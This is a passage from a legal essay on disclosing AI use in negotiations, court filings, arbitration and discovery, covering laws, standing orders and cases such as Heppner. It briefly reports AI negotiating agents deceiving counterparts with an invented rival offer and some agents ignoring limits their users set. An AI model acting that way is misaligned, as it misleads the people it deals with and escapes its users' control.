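Other experiments on AI coaching test whether it works, but not what happens when the opponent finds out. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard describes one that gives negotiators live suggestions for their chat messages in styles such as warm or dominant. In another, registered as *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, researchers at Hunan University planned 2,000 approaches to sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, to see whether AI helps buyers get a lower price.

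A better test would give some negotiators real AI advice and randomly vary whether their opponents hear nothing, a voluntary disclosure, or a truthful statement that the negotiator had no AI. It could also tell some opponents that the negotiator had hired a human coach. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether people dislike AI in particular or bargain differently against anyone who is well prepared.

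### Does a worse deal count against disclosure?

A homeowner who reveals that the roof leaks will get less for the house. The lower price shows that the information mattered to the buyer, which is usually a reason for requiring disclosure, not against it. By the same reasoning, the lower offers to ChatGPT could support a duty to disclose its use.

The comparison doesn't fit the labelling experiment, because a leaking roof changes what the buyer gets, while the AI label changed nothing about the other player, who was a person with the same rules and incentives as everyone else. Players who offered less were acting on a false belief about whom they faced. If the labels had been true, the players might still have been reacting to a stereotype or sensibly adjusting to an opponent who bargains differently, and the experiment can't separate those motives.

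Suppose they were adjusting sensibly. Someone who knows that an AI agent tends to accept low offers will make a low offer. The Osaka agent's opponents could have done this, because it accepted more than 80% of opening offers below half. Knowing this helps an opponent in the same way as knowing the lowest price the agent would accept, which negotiators are allowed to keep to themselves.

How much the penalty should count against disclosure therefore depends on why the opponent wants to know. The user's worse deal is a good reason to stay silent if the opponent only wants to bargain harder, but a poor one if they want to check facts the AI might have invented or keep their own messages out of a company's training data. None of the experiments measured how often people would use a disclosure for each purpose.

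### What negotiators must say today

US law lets negotiators keep quiet about most things. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant bought tobacco knowing that the War of 1812 had ended, which would soon push up the price. The seller didn't know. The Supreme Court said the buyer had no duty to pass on news that both sides could have found out. But the seller had asked whether there was any news affecting the price, and the court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the buyer had misled him.

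Modern fraud law keeps that distinction. The deceived party generally has to show that the other side knowingly made a false statement about a material fact, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money by doing so. Silence can also count as deception, for example when it leaves a half-truth uncorrected or when one party owes the other a special duty of loyalty. A buyer who asked a chatbot what to offer for a car fits none of these, and the car and the money are the same whether or not the buyer used one.

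A buyer who used AI but says "no" when the seller asks has made a false statement. To win a lawsuit over it, the seller would have to prove that the fact was material, meaning that a reasonable person would give it weight in deciding or that the buyer knew this seller did. The seller's question is some evidence that the buyer knew. The experiments on delegation suggest that many people would give weight to whether an AI makes the decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about AI advice. The seller would also have to prove a loss, which is hard when the buyer paid a fair price, so a lie about AI help would rarely be worth suing over.

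Lawyers have a stricter rule. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which states adopt in their own versions, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone while representing a client, whether or not the statement causes a loss. Under the rule's official commentary, estimates of value and statements about what a client would accept usually don't count as statements of fact. A lawyer can therefore say that $80,000 is her client's final figure when it isn't. But she can't say that her firm's software predicted a jury award of $300,000 when it predicted $90,000, because that is a claim about something that happened. The rule doesn't require her to mention the software.

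Other laws apply when a person deals with the AI itself. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Providers can omit it if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and some police uses are exempt. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

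Article 50(1) clearly covers the haggling bots that some businesses already use. Fu and colleagues mention Walmart, whose chatbots negotiate terms with suppliers, and the clothing retailer ASOS, which has let shoppers bargain with a bot called Nibble. In Europe, a supplier's sales manager is as entitled to notice as a shopper, because the article protects people generally and not only consumers. It doesn't entitle someone to notice when their human opponent is reading out a chatbot's advice, since they never interact with the AI themselves.

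American states have narrower rules:

- **California.** Since July 2019, it has been illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message and so bring about a sale or influence a vote. A clear statement that the account is a bot avoids liability.
- **Utah.** A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must admit it when the customer clearly asks. The state adopted a disclosure law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. Licensed professions, such as medicine, must volunteer the information in some high-risk conversations.
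- **Maine.** Since September 2025, businesses have had to tell consumers about a chatbot if a reasonable consumer might otherwise take it for a human.

Someone violates California's rule only by deceiving people about both the bot and the content, so it is hard to break by accident. Utah's rule comes closest to the ethical distinction between staying silent and answering falsely, and it leaves the customer to ask about AI.

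New York requires businesses that use an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the requirement violated retailers' freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in October 2025, and the law took effect on 10 November. The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation.

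The notice shows that the price is personalized. It doesn't reveal which data the seller used or whether other people pay less, so it gives a shopper more reason to compare prices elsewhere than help in deciding what to offer. A haggling bot that checks a shopper's purchase history before naming a price would probably need to show the notice. A human salesperson who bases a price on the customer's watch doesn't have to disclose that, and a customer who uses software to decide what to pay doesn't have to disclose it either.

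### Agents that write and buy for their users

Most of these laws are written for cases where the business has the AI and the consumer doesn't. Personal agents that send emails and make purchases reverse that. Suppose Maria tells her agent to find a used cargo bike for under $1,500. It writes to a private seller in her name, offers $1,200, and falsely says she has another bike lined up for $1,150.

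If the seller lives in Lyon, Article 50(1) seems to apply. The provider built the agent to write to people, so it should have made the agent identify itself as AI. Maria has no duty under that provision because it binds providers, not users. If the agent writes to a company's agent and no person takes part, there is nobody to inform.

If the seller lives in Portland, Maine, he probably gets no notice, because Maine's law protects consumers from businesses and he is the seller. Utah's law has the same limitation, and New York's covers only prices that businesses set. In California, he would have to show that someone meant to deceive him. Maria may not have known what her agent wrote, so intent could be hard to show. California's statute also may not cover a private email, since it defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and apps.

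The imaginary second bike is a bigger legal problem for Maria than the missing notice. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did, so Maria can't escape the purchase just because she never read the emails. She probably hasn't committed fraud if she didn't know about the lie. But US contract law generally lets a party cancel a deal that rests on a material false statement, even an innocent one, so the seller might be able to undo the sale.

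A lawyer who lets such an agent negotiate for a client without reading its messages has less excuse if it invents a rival offer, because the American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers must supervise their use of AI.

Users may also want their agents to be less honest than they are themselves. Young (2020), in *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics*, describes an experiment by Johnathan Mell and colleagues in which 741 people imagined negotiating for something important, such as a house. Those who imagined programming a bot to negotiate approved more of deceptive tactics, such as faking anger to win a concession, than those who imagined negotiating themselves. The study used a questionnaire and predates the widespread use of chatbots, but it gives the bike seller a reason, unrelated to driving a harder bargain, to want a notice.

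AI agents can also fail their own users. In simulated retail negotiations, buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than buyers whose agent was equally good, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. Some agents also ignored limits their users had set. Telling the seller that the buyer was using AI would not have prevented either problem, and it might have alerted the seller to a weakness to exploit.

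If the bike seller asks whether he is writing to a person, the agent can say no or decline to answer. If it claims to be a person, none of the three state laws clearly applies. The seller would have to rely on ordinary misrepresentation law and show that the answer affected the deal. He would have a better case than the car seller whose buyer had only asked a chatbot for advice, because here the AI was conducting the negotiation.

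## What must parties to a lawsuit say about their use of AI?

A judge can order both sides in a lawsuit to say whether they used AI, and can reject their filings if they don't. Nobody has that power in a negotiation, so negotiators can usually keep quiet about AI. The US federal courts have no common rule on disclosure, so a lawyer with cases before three judges may have to sign three different statements, or none. Most disclosure orders are meant to keep invented citations out of court. The opponent learns about the AI mainly because it receives a copy of every filing.

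### Four American orders

In *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California announced General Order 210, which has applied to every pleading, motion and other paper filed there since 1 January 2026. On the accompanying form, *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), the party or the party's lawyer names the generative AI programs used to prepare the paper. They also sign a statement that they checked the facts and the law using printed law reports, traditional legal databases or other reliable means "outside of AI". They don't have to explain what the programs did or which passages they wrote, and the form lists no penalty.

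Twelve days before the announcement, Judge J. Barrett Marum of the same court ruled in *Gladstone v. Peatross* (2025) on whether to sanction a lawyer who had prepared a motion with generative AI. He said at the start that using AI was not in itself the problem. General Order 210 is consistent with that view because it lets lawyers use AI as long as they check the result by other means.

In the Middle District of Florida, Judge Berger requires a certificate even from people who don't use AI. Under her standing order of April 2026, every filing must end with a statement that either the filer used no generative AI, or a person reviewed all the AI-drafted language, including any that a human later edited, and confirmed that the cited authorities exist and support the filing. The filer doesn't have to name the program. Judge Berger may strike a filing that lacks the certificate without considering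 its arguments or letting the party correct it. After repeated failures, a party can lose the case, and she may report a lawyer to the licensing authority.

In June 2024, seven judges of the Western District of North Carolina issued an order that bans the use of AI in research for a filing, except for the AI built into four legal databases, including Westlaw and Lexis, according to Ropes & Gray. Michelle Yeary, who surveyed such orders for the Drug & Device Law blog in 2026, writes that filers must certify that they obeyed the ban and that a lawyer or paralegal checked every statement and citation.

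Breaking this order doesn't always lead to a penalty. Berman (2026), in *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*, describes *Smith v. Polk Co.*, in which a lawyer left out the certificate and filed a brief with fabricated quotations. She had relied on a LexisNexis program to check her citations. She told the court that the AI program in her practice "cannot hallucinate", but didn't name it. The judge found her explanation well short of what he expected, but gave her only a warning because she had accepted responsibility.

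Some judges require disclosure only after AI has caused a problem. In April 2026 Laud Essandoh, who was suing Capital One in the Eastern District of Texas, admitted that errors in his part of a joint report came from generative AI. Magistrate Judge Davis (2026), in *Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, then required filers to attach a certificate to anything they prepared with AI's help. The certificate must name each tool, explain how the filer used it, and confirm the accuracy of every part prepared with it. The order also binds Capital One's lawyers.

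| Order | When the filer must make a statement | What the filer must state | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Order 210, San Diego | when they used generative AI | names of programs; accuracy checked outside AI | none listed on the form |
| Judge Berger, Florida | always | AI used or not; if used, a person reviewed the text and citations | striking, dismissal, default, professional discipline |
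| Western District of North Carolina | always | no AI research outside approved databases; a person checked everything | only a warning in *Smith v. Polk Co.* |
| *Essandoh v. Capital One*, Texas | when AI helped | each tool, how they used it, accuracy confirmed | striking, dismissal, fines |

### Gaps in the wording

Lawyers still have to work out which uses count. General Order 210 covers content that a program creates in response to a prompt, including later additions to a draft, but usually not grammar checkers, paraphrasing tools or "text polishers". Asking ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph could fall into either category, because it involves both prompting a generative program and polishing text.

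Judge Berger's certificate leaves a different gap, for people who used AI only to find cases. They can't safely claim to have used none in the "drafting and preparation" of the filing, but the certificate's alternative statement is about using AI in drafting, which they didn't do.

Judge Moe, who sits in the same Florida district, tried to remove such doubts in her *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Filers must copy one of two certificates word for word and sign it under penalty of perjury. Anyone unsure whether a tool counts as AI must disclose it and may note the uncertainty. Traditional use of Westlaw, LexisNexis or a search engine doesn't count. Both certificates also commit the signer to reading every cited case, whether or not a chatbot was involved. But cautious filers will disclose trivial uses, and readers will have to study each description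 to find the important ones.

Magistrate Judge Horan's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the local rule in the Northern District of Texas. A party who uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page, and a party who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that AI prepared no part of it. Judge Davis's order in the Essandoh case similarly treats a missing certificate as a sign that the filer used no AI. These rules spare people who don't use AI any paperwork, but a self-represented litigant who uses AI and has never heard of the Texas rule can make a false certification just by filing a brief.

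The person who signs may not know how a colleague wrote the first draft. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) addresses this by requiring a signature from everyone who contributed to the drafting. Judge Moe requires only one signature but makes the signer answer for other people's work. Judge Moe's approach is simpler for a large firm, but Judge Wang's is more likely to reach the junior lawyer who used the chatbot.

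None of these statements proves that anyone did the checking. Judge Cronan of the Southern District of New York therefore has filers list the steps they took, which gives him something specific to question if a citation turns out to be false. His *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) also has a box for filers to admit that they didn't review the filing, with a reminder that this breaks his rules.

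### Who benefits from the statement?

Judge Moe explains her order almost entirely by the cost to the court. She writes that a filing prepared with little effort can force taxpayers to pay for a judge's time on an argument with no legal support. Other judges also consider the burden on the opposing party. Judge Davis quotes the *Mata* ruling on the time and money an opponent spends exposing invented cases, and Judge Horan makes a similar point about briefs that take longer to answer than to create.

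These costs are a good reason to make people check their work, but a weaker reason to make them disclose AI use, because careful opponents look up citations anyway. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff accused a lawyer named Renfer of misquoting court decisions. The plaintiff didn't need an AI certificate to notice that Renfer had cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.

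The certificate rule is meant to protect the judge, but it can also give the opposing party an advantage. Yeary calls the new statements "litigation tools" and advises lawyers to read the other side's carefully, because they can help in challenging a filing or asking for sanctions.

The US State Department tried to use a certificate this way in *Mayar v. United States Department of State* (2025). Mouhsina Mayar and her son Najibullah, who had fled Afghanistan, were suing without a lawyer to stop a travel ban from keeping out three close relatives. They filed a motion without the certificate that the Western District of North Carolina requires, and the government asked the court to strike the motion. The Mayars replied that they hadn't known about the rule and certified that they had used AI only for translation, but the government maintained its request.

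Judge Kenneth Bell refused to strike the motion, although he denied it for other reasons. He said the certificate was meant to protect the court, not to defeat valid filings by people who don't know the rule and correct the mistake when they learn of it. He added that common sense should have led the government to raise the matter with the Mayars first. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs' Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) contrasts his ruling with one from a federal court in Georgia, which struck a self-represented plaintiff's motion that lacked the certificate. The two cases differed somewhat, because the Georgia plaintiff's papers also contained suspect citations.

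A few orders affect the opponent more directly. One from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia forbids parties from putting anything covered by a protective order into an AI tool. Protective orders limit what litigants can do with confidential documents they receive from each other, so this rule protects the opponent's secrets even if the opponent never learns that AI was used. In the Northern District of Ohio, Judge Boyko's *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* bans AI from the preparation of filings, except for information found through search engines. It also requires parties to tell the court immediately if they discover AI use in the case, including by their opponent.

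### An attempt to strike down a disclosure order

In April 2026, Hessert, the plaintiff in a lawsuit against a non-profit, the Street Dog Coalition, challenged Judge Wang's AI order. He argued that it forced him to speak, violated his rights to due process and equal protection, and intruded on work product. He also accused the judge of legislating from the bench. Judge Wang listed these objections and rejected them all in one sentence, "These arguments are without merit."

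Other courts can cite the result, but that passage gives them no reasoning to follow. Reason's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, supplies the missing argument on free speech. Courts already make lawyers state how many words a brief contains, when they sent it to the other side, and who paid for certain briefs filed by outsiders. They also restrict what lawyers can say in court. Requiring a factual statement about AI is much like these rules, so the free-speech objection looks weak.

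The work-product objection deserves more attention than it got. *Cendant* protected a consultant's advice but not the fact that the consultant helped. Under that approach, a court could probably still require a party to disclose only that it used AI. Judge Wang's sample certificate for lawyers goes a little further by including a statement that the client knew about the AI use and agreed to it, which discloses part of a lawyer-client conversation. She offers the wording only as an illustration, so a lawyer could presumably leave that statement out.

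Judge Wang's order lets a party refile after she strikes a paper for lacking a certificate. Judge Berger's order doesn't guarantee that chance, so a litigant who lost a claim under it over a missing certificate would have a better due process argument than Hessert did.

### Would the existing duties be enough?

The Fifth Circuit's abandoned rule would have covered both lawyers and self-represented litigants. A "material misrepresentation" in the certificate could have led the court to strike the document or impose sanctions, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explains that the court decided a special rule was unnecessary. Many of the thirteen comments it received relied on lawyers' existing duties, and the court could also discipline lawyers under its general powers. It posted a reminder on its website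 instead.

The *Fletcher* case tested that decision. Heather Hersh, a lawyer appealing against a sanctions award, filed a reply brief in which the judges found sixteen fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Asked to explain, she first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. She didn't admit using it until the court asked directly, and then claimed it had only helped her organise her arguments and shorten long paragraphs. The court didn't believe her and fined her $2,500.

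Supporters of special orders could argue that a certificate would have required Hersh to address her use of AI before she filed. She might then have checked the quotations, and if she had lied, the court could have punished her for signing a false statement. But someone prepared to mislead judges who already suspect her might well sign a false form. The general rules also allowed the court to find out what had happened and penalise it. They didn't stop her from filing the brief, though, and Chief Judge Elrod acknowledged that the wider problem was "getting worse—not better".

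Even without a special order, a lawyer who finds a false citation has good reason to admit AI use. Berman describes *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn Newtown*, decided in Connecticut in August 2026, in which a lawyer wrote a brief himself and then used Claude, ChatGPT and a paid legal tool to improve it. He confirmed that the cases existed but didn't properly check the quotations and page numbers. In deciding on a penalty, the judge considered whether the lawyer had checked the citations himself and whether he had promptly disclosed the AI use and corrected the errors. The judge counted the lawyer's candour in his favour, but still ordered him to pay $3,500 and referred him to a disciplinary committee.

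This kind of disclosure comes when it is most useful, because the court and the opponent already know that something is wrong and an explanation helps them judge what else in the brief to distrust. It doesn't require any statement from the many lawyers whose AI-assisted briefs are accurate.

Judges can also remind people to check their work without asking whether they used AI. In the Western District of North Carolina, a paragraph on AI in Judge Orso's standard *Pretrial Order and Case Management Plan* (2026) tells lawyers and self-represented litigants to verify every statement and citation, and warns that the court may strike any filing that contains hallucinated ones. The paragraph doesn't itself require a statement about AI use. Someone without a lawyer will probably learn more from these instructions than from a reference to Rule 11.

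State courts disagree as well. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy permits AI in court proceedings and advises against requiring disclosure in pleadings. Texas Chief Justice Jimmy Blacklock has said his court will discuss a complete ban, according to UNC Law Library.

### Do the orders reduce false citations?

No study seems to compare false citations in courts with and without disclosure orders. In February 2024, about 2% of federal district and magistrate judges had signed such orders, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. Many more have signed them since, and false citations have continued. The Fifth Circuit cites French lawyer Damien Charlotin's database, which by 18 February 2026 listed 239 US cases of hallucinations by lawyers alone. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* includes the headline "Judges' AI Orders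 Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist".

These figures don't show that the orders failed. Lawyers used AI more during the same period, and judges and opponents became better at spotting its mistakes. Without the orders there might have been more false citations. Individual cases such as *Smith v. Polk Co.* show only that an order doesn't prevent every error.

Comparing judges within one district would work better than comparing whole districts. Judges may adopt an order after a run of bad filings, which would make a comparison between districts misleading. Federal trial courts assign many cases at random, so cases before a judge with an AI order should otherwise resemble those before a colleague without one. A researcher could sample briefs from both groups and check every citation, instead of counting only the errors that a judge mentioned. It would also help to separate judges who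 require disclosure from those who, like Judge Orso, stress checking. If false citations fell equally under both kinds of order, the checking instruction would probably be the cause.

Until someone does this, the case for disclosure orders rests on a plausible guess that signing a statement makes people more careful. That guess is more convincing for a litigant who has never heard of AI hallucinations than for a lawyer who has signed the same form many times.

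### Canada, Australia and England

Canada's Federal Court expects parties to disclose their use of AI to each other as well as to the court. Under a notice it issued in December 2023 and revised in May 2024, anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content must declare this in the first paragraph. The court has said that it won't draw an adverse inference from the declaration alone. This partly answers the objection that disclosure carries a stigma, but no court can promise that the opponent won't draw such an inference.

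The Canadian rule depends more on whether AI wrote the text than on how much AI influenced it. A party needn't declare AI that only criticised a draft or suggested changes, if a person considered the suggestions and made the changes by hand. A chatbot could therefore supply the winning argument without any declaration, while a routine summary that it wrote would need one. The rule makes sense if the aim is to warn readers about machine-written text, but it would be a poor way to tell an opponent how much help the other side had.

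The penalties have been modest. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration lawyer relied on an AI research tool without declaring it and cited cases that didn't exist. The court ordered the lawyer to pay C$100 personally.

The rules of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, depend more on the kind of document. Its practice note, which took effect in February 2025, allows generative AI in written arguments. The author must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, and can't rely on AI alone for these checks. The note generally forbids using generative AI to produce the content of witness statements and affidavits, which are sworn written evidence. An affidavit must also state that nobody used generative AI to produce its content. An expert who wants to draft any part of a report with generative AI needs the court's permission first.

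In England and Wales, the courts rely mainly on lawyers' professional duties. In June 2025 the High Court warned in *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* that lawyers who cite invented authorities could face referral to their regulator or contempt proceedings. It didn't create a general duty to disclose AI use. The Civil Justice Council's proposals would keep this approach for lawyers' arguments and add declarations about AI use for some evidence. The Council is only an advisory body, so its interim report doesn't bind litigants.

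So a litigant who used Claude to draft an argument could have to declare it in Ottawa and verify the citations in Sydney. In London, they might have to do neither unless a judge asked, though a lawyer there would still be responsible for any errors. Only the Canadian rule makes telling the opponent about the drafting an end in itself.

### Arbitration

In arbitration, the parties pay a private tribunal to decide their dispute, and they can agree on much of the procedure. A party who wants to know whether the other side uses AI can therefore ask for a disclosure clause at the start, before either side has anything to hide. Few litigants in a public court have that option.

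The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, published a guideline on AI in 2025. It lets arbitrators direct the parties to disclose AI use, particularly when it could affect the evidence or the outcome. It includes a model agreement and a model procedural order, so the two sides can settle in advance which tools to allow and what to disclose. The guideline has effect only when the parties adopt it or the tribunal draws on it.

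The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines take a narrower view. They treat disclosure as generally unnecessary and leave exceptions to be decided case by case, with regard for fairness and legal privilege. When disclosure is appropriate, they suggest it could include the tool's version and settings, how the party used it, and the full prompt and output. That is far more than the San Diego form asks for. So much detail would make sense for an AI-generated damages calculation that the other side needs to reproduce, but for a brief it would expose arguments the party had discarded.

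Arbitrators have another reason to settle the question early. A losing party usually can't appeal an award on the ground that the tribunal got the law or the facts wrong, but it may ask a court to set the award aside if the procedure was unfair. A party that discovers after losing that evidence was produced with undisclosed AI could try that argument, but would find it harder if it had agreed to the rules beforehand.

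### Why evidence faces stricter rules

Nobody can look up a witness's memory the way they can look up a citation. If a chatbot changes "I think he said Tuesday" to "He told me it would be Tuesday" in a witness statement, the judge sees a more confident witness and has no way to know that the witness was unsure. The opponent can question the witness at trial, but by then the witness may have reread the polished version often enough to believe it.

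Evidence created or altered by AI raises a related problem. A search for the case usually reveals a false citation, but an expert may need weeks to expose a fabricated recording. The opponent needs notice before trial to hire that expert. Disclosure therefore helps the opponent directly, which is seldom true of a statement that AI helped with a brief.

Cabarrus County, North Carolina, bases its rule on this difference. Judge Marty McGee's revised order of December 2025 requires parties to disclose AI that creates, alters or analyses evidence, but not AI that helps with research or drafting, according to RAILS (2026), a newsletter on responsible AI in legal services. An earlier version, which Ropes & Gray summarised, required parties to disclose AI-created evidence and raise any suspicion of a deepfake before trial. According to Denning, in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*,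 no other trial court district in the state has adopted an order on AI.

Yeary reports that Magistrate Judge Kang of the Northern District of California requires parties to identify AI-drafted text in their filings and keep a record of it. Kang requires more for AI-generated evidence. Parties must notify the other side during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and provide a declaration that the material is authentic.

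Courts worried about rewritten testimony long before chatbots existed. English lawyers have traditionally drafted their witnesses' statements, and judges complained that they sounded like legal argument. Since April 2021, a practice direction for the Business and Property Courts has required trial witness statements to use the witness's own words where practicable. Under the same direction, lawyers should avoid preparing statements in ways that could alter the witness's memory. A rule against AI-written testimony extends that concern to AI, which can produce a fluent statement before anyone has properly interviewed the witness.

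## Can an opponent obtain AI records through discovery?

An opponent may learn from an AI certificate that the other side used Claude, but not what that side asked it. To find out, the opponent can use discovery, which lets each side demand relevant documents from the other, question people under oath, and subpoena records from outsiders such as OpenAI. In 2026, judges mostly refused to make litigants hand over their own chats, but they ordered one party to disclose the prompts behind an expert's report.

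### What discovery can't reach

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Clients can easily lose the privilege. If a client forwards the lawyer's email to a friend, the opponent can usually demand to see it.

Material prepared for a lawsuit, called work product, usually stays protected if a party shows it to a friend. It loses that protection if the party gives it to the opponent or leaves it where the opponent is likely to get it. A judge can still order a party to produce factual work product if the opponent has a substantial need for it and couldn't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Notes on opinions and strategy are much harder to obtain. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California gave lawyers' prompts this stronger protection because the lawyers had designed them to test ChatGPT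 before suing OpenAI.

The work-product doctrine comes from *Hickman v. Taylor*, which arose after a tugboat sank and five of its crew died. The owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors, and a lawyer for one of the dead men's families demanded his records of the interviews. The Supreme Court agreed that neither side should hide the facts, but it refused the demand because the family's lawyer could interview the survivors himself. As the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law recounts, the court thought lawyers needed "a certain degree of privacy" to sort the facts and plan a case. It also feared that lawyers would stop writing things down if opponents could read their notes on demand.

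That fear applies to chatbots too, because a litigant who tests arguments on ChatGPT leaves a written record of doubts that someone with a lawyer might only say aloud.

### A defendant who consulted Claude

Judge Rakoff (2026) held in *United States v. Heppner* that neither privilege nor work product protected a defendant's recorded exchanges with Claude from prosecutors. In 2025, Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, knew that federal prosecutors were investigating him. He had lawyers, but he used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on the defences he might raise, and later gave the reports to his lawyers. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

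The privilege claim failed partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and partly because the exchanges weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said the company collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, trained on them, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, because his lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. But they hadn't told him to use it. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books sometimes does.

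Rakoff relied on Second Circuit decisions that describe the work-product doctrine as protecting material prepared by lawyers or at their request. Heppner's lawyers conceded that his reports didn't reflect their strategy when he wrote them, although the reports had affected it. Rakoff therefore found that the protection had never applied, so he didn't have to decide whether using Claude would have waived it.

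The prosecutors had obtained the documents with a search warrant, not through discovery. Under the federal rules for criminal discovery, defendants don't have to hand over documents they made for their defence. Rakoff held that this rule didn't cover papers the FBI had already seized, but it might have protected Heppner's chats if prosecutors had asked him for them in discovery.

A jury convicted Heppner of fraud and other charges in May 2026. The court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*). If his lawyers challenge the ruling on Claude, the Second Circuit could reconsider how broadly its own decisions apply. No appeals court seems to have ruled on a litigant's chatbot records yet.

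### A plaintiff who was her own lawyer

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) refused to make Sohyon Warner give her former employer her AI records. The ruling came on 10 February 2026, the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court. The company had asked for everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti said the request came after the deadline and the information was irrelevant or too marginal to justify the demand.

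Patti added that work product protected the records anyway. The federal civil rule covers material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", so Warner could claim the protection without a lawyer. Using ChatGPT didn't waive it, because a chatbot is a tool, not an adversary, and was unlikely to pass her prompts to the company. Patti gave the company the same protection, denying Warner's request for two internal investigation reports that it had prepared for litigation.

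### Do the two rulings conflict?

The law firm Perkins Coie argues in *Heppner and Gilbarco* that the rulings apply the same principles to different facts. This is right about confidentiality, because Rakoff discussed Anthropic's privacy policy when considering privilege, which requires confidentiality, while Patti was deciding whether Warner had waived work-product protection, which is harder to lose than privilege. The choice of chatbot doesn't explain the different results, since ChatGPT's terms were similar to Claude's, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law.

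The rulings also differ on whose preparation is protected. In Colorado, Magistrate Judge Braswell (2026) declined to follow Rakoff in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, where the plaintiff was self-represented. One reason was that Heppner's case was criminal, while the civil rule expressly protects a party's own work. The other was that Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, while someone without a lawyer is both client and advocate.

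But Rakoff's reasoning extends beyond criminal cases. He rejected *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil decision that had protected a plaintiff's own preparation without proof that a lawyer directed it. A plaintiff who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot alone might therefore have to disclose the chats if Rakoff hears the case, but not if the judge follows the wording of the civil rule. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), called Rakoff's work-product decision surprising and the civil rule "about as clear as a rule can be".

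A Texas judge faced almost that situation in June. In *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a man who helped run a company used ChatGPT in connection with its lawsuit, although he was neither a lawyer nor representing himself. Judge Grant Dorfman protected the chats from discovery, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026). He applied a Texas rule that, like the federal civil rule, covers a party's own preparation.

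Judges have not yet considered some facts that could matter. Dunning, Kolodner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* that Rakoff didn't address whether Heppner had opted out of training, or whether anyone at Anthropic would ever have read his chats. Neither he nor Patti considered a business version of a chatbot with negotiated confidentiality terms. Someone who used one on a lawyer's instructions would have a much better claim to privilege than Heppner did.

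### The argument over Heppner's chats

The most detailed criticism of Rakoff's ruling comes from Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company makes AI for courts. They argue that he mistook software for a participant in the conversation. They say he should have asked first whether the information was protected, and then whether putting it into Claude created the same risks as telling a person, who can testify about it, hand it over under a court order, or decide to reveal it. They compare Claude to an online word processor, which also stores users' text on a company's computers under terms that allow some access.

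Langan, a law clerk to a federal judge, and two student interns replied in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026). They argue that when a company trains on users' prompts, a later model could repeat some of the text to a stranger, a risk that a word processor may not pose. They cite experiments in which researchers extracted long passages of books from several models, including one version of Claude. But models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in their training data, so they are usually less likely to memorise one man's legal worries than a famous book. Langan and colleagues accept that the risk may be very small.

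The comparison with a word processor matters because privilege can cover notes that a client writes to show a lawyer. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from such notes because Heppner had shared their contents with Claude first. That distinction is much weaker if Claude is only a tool.

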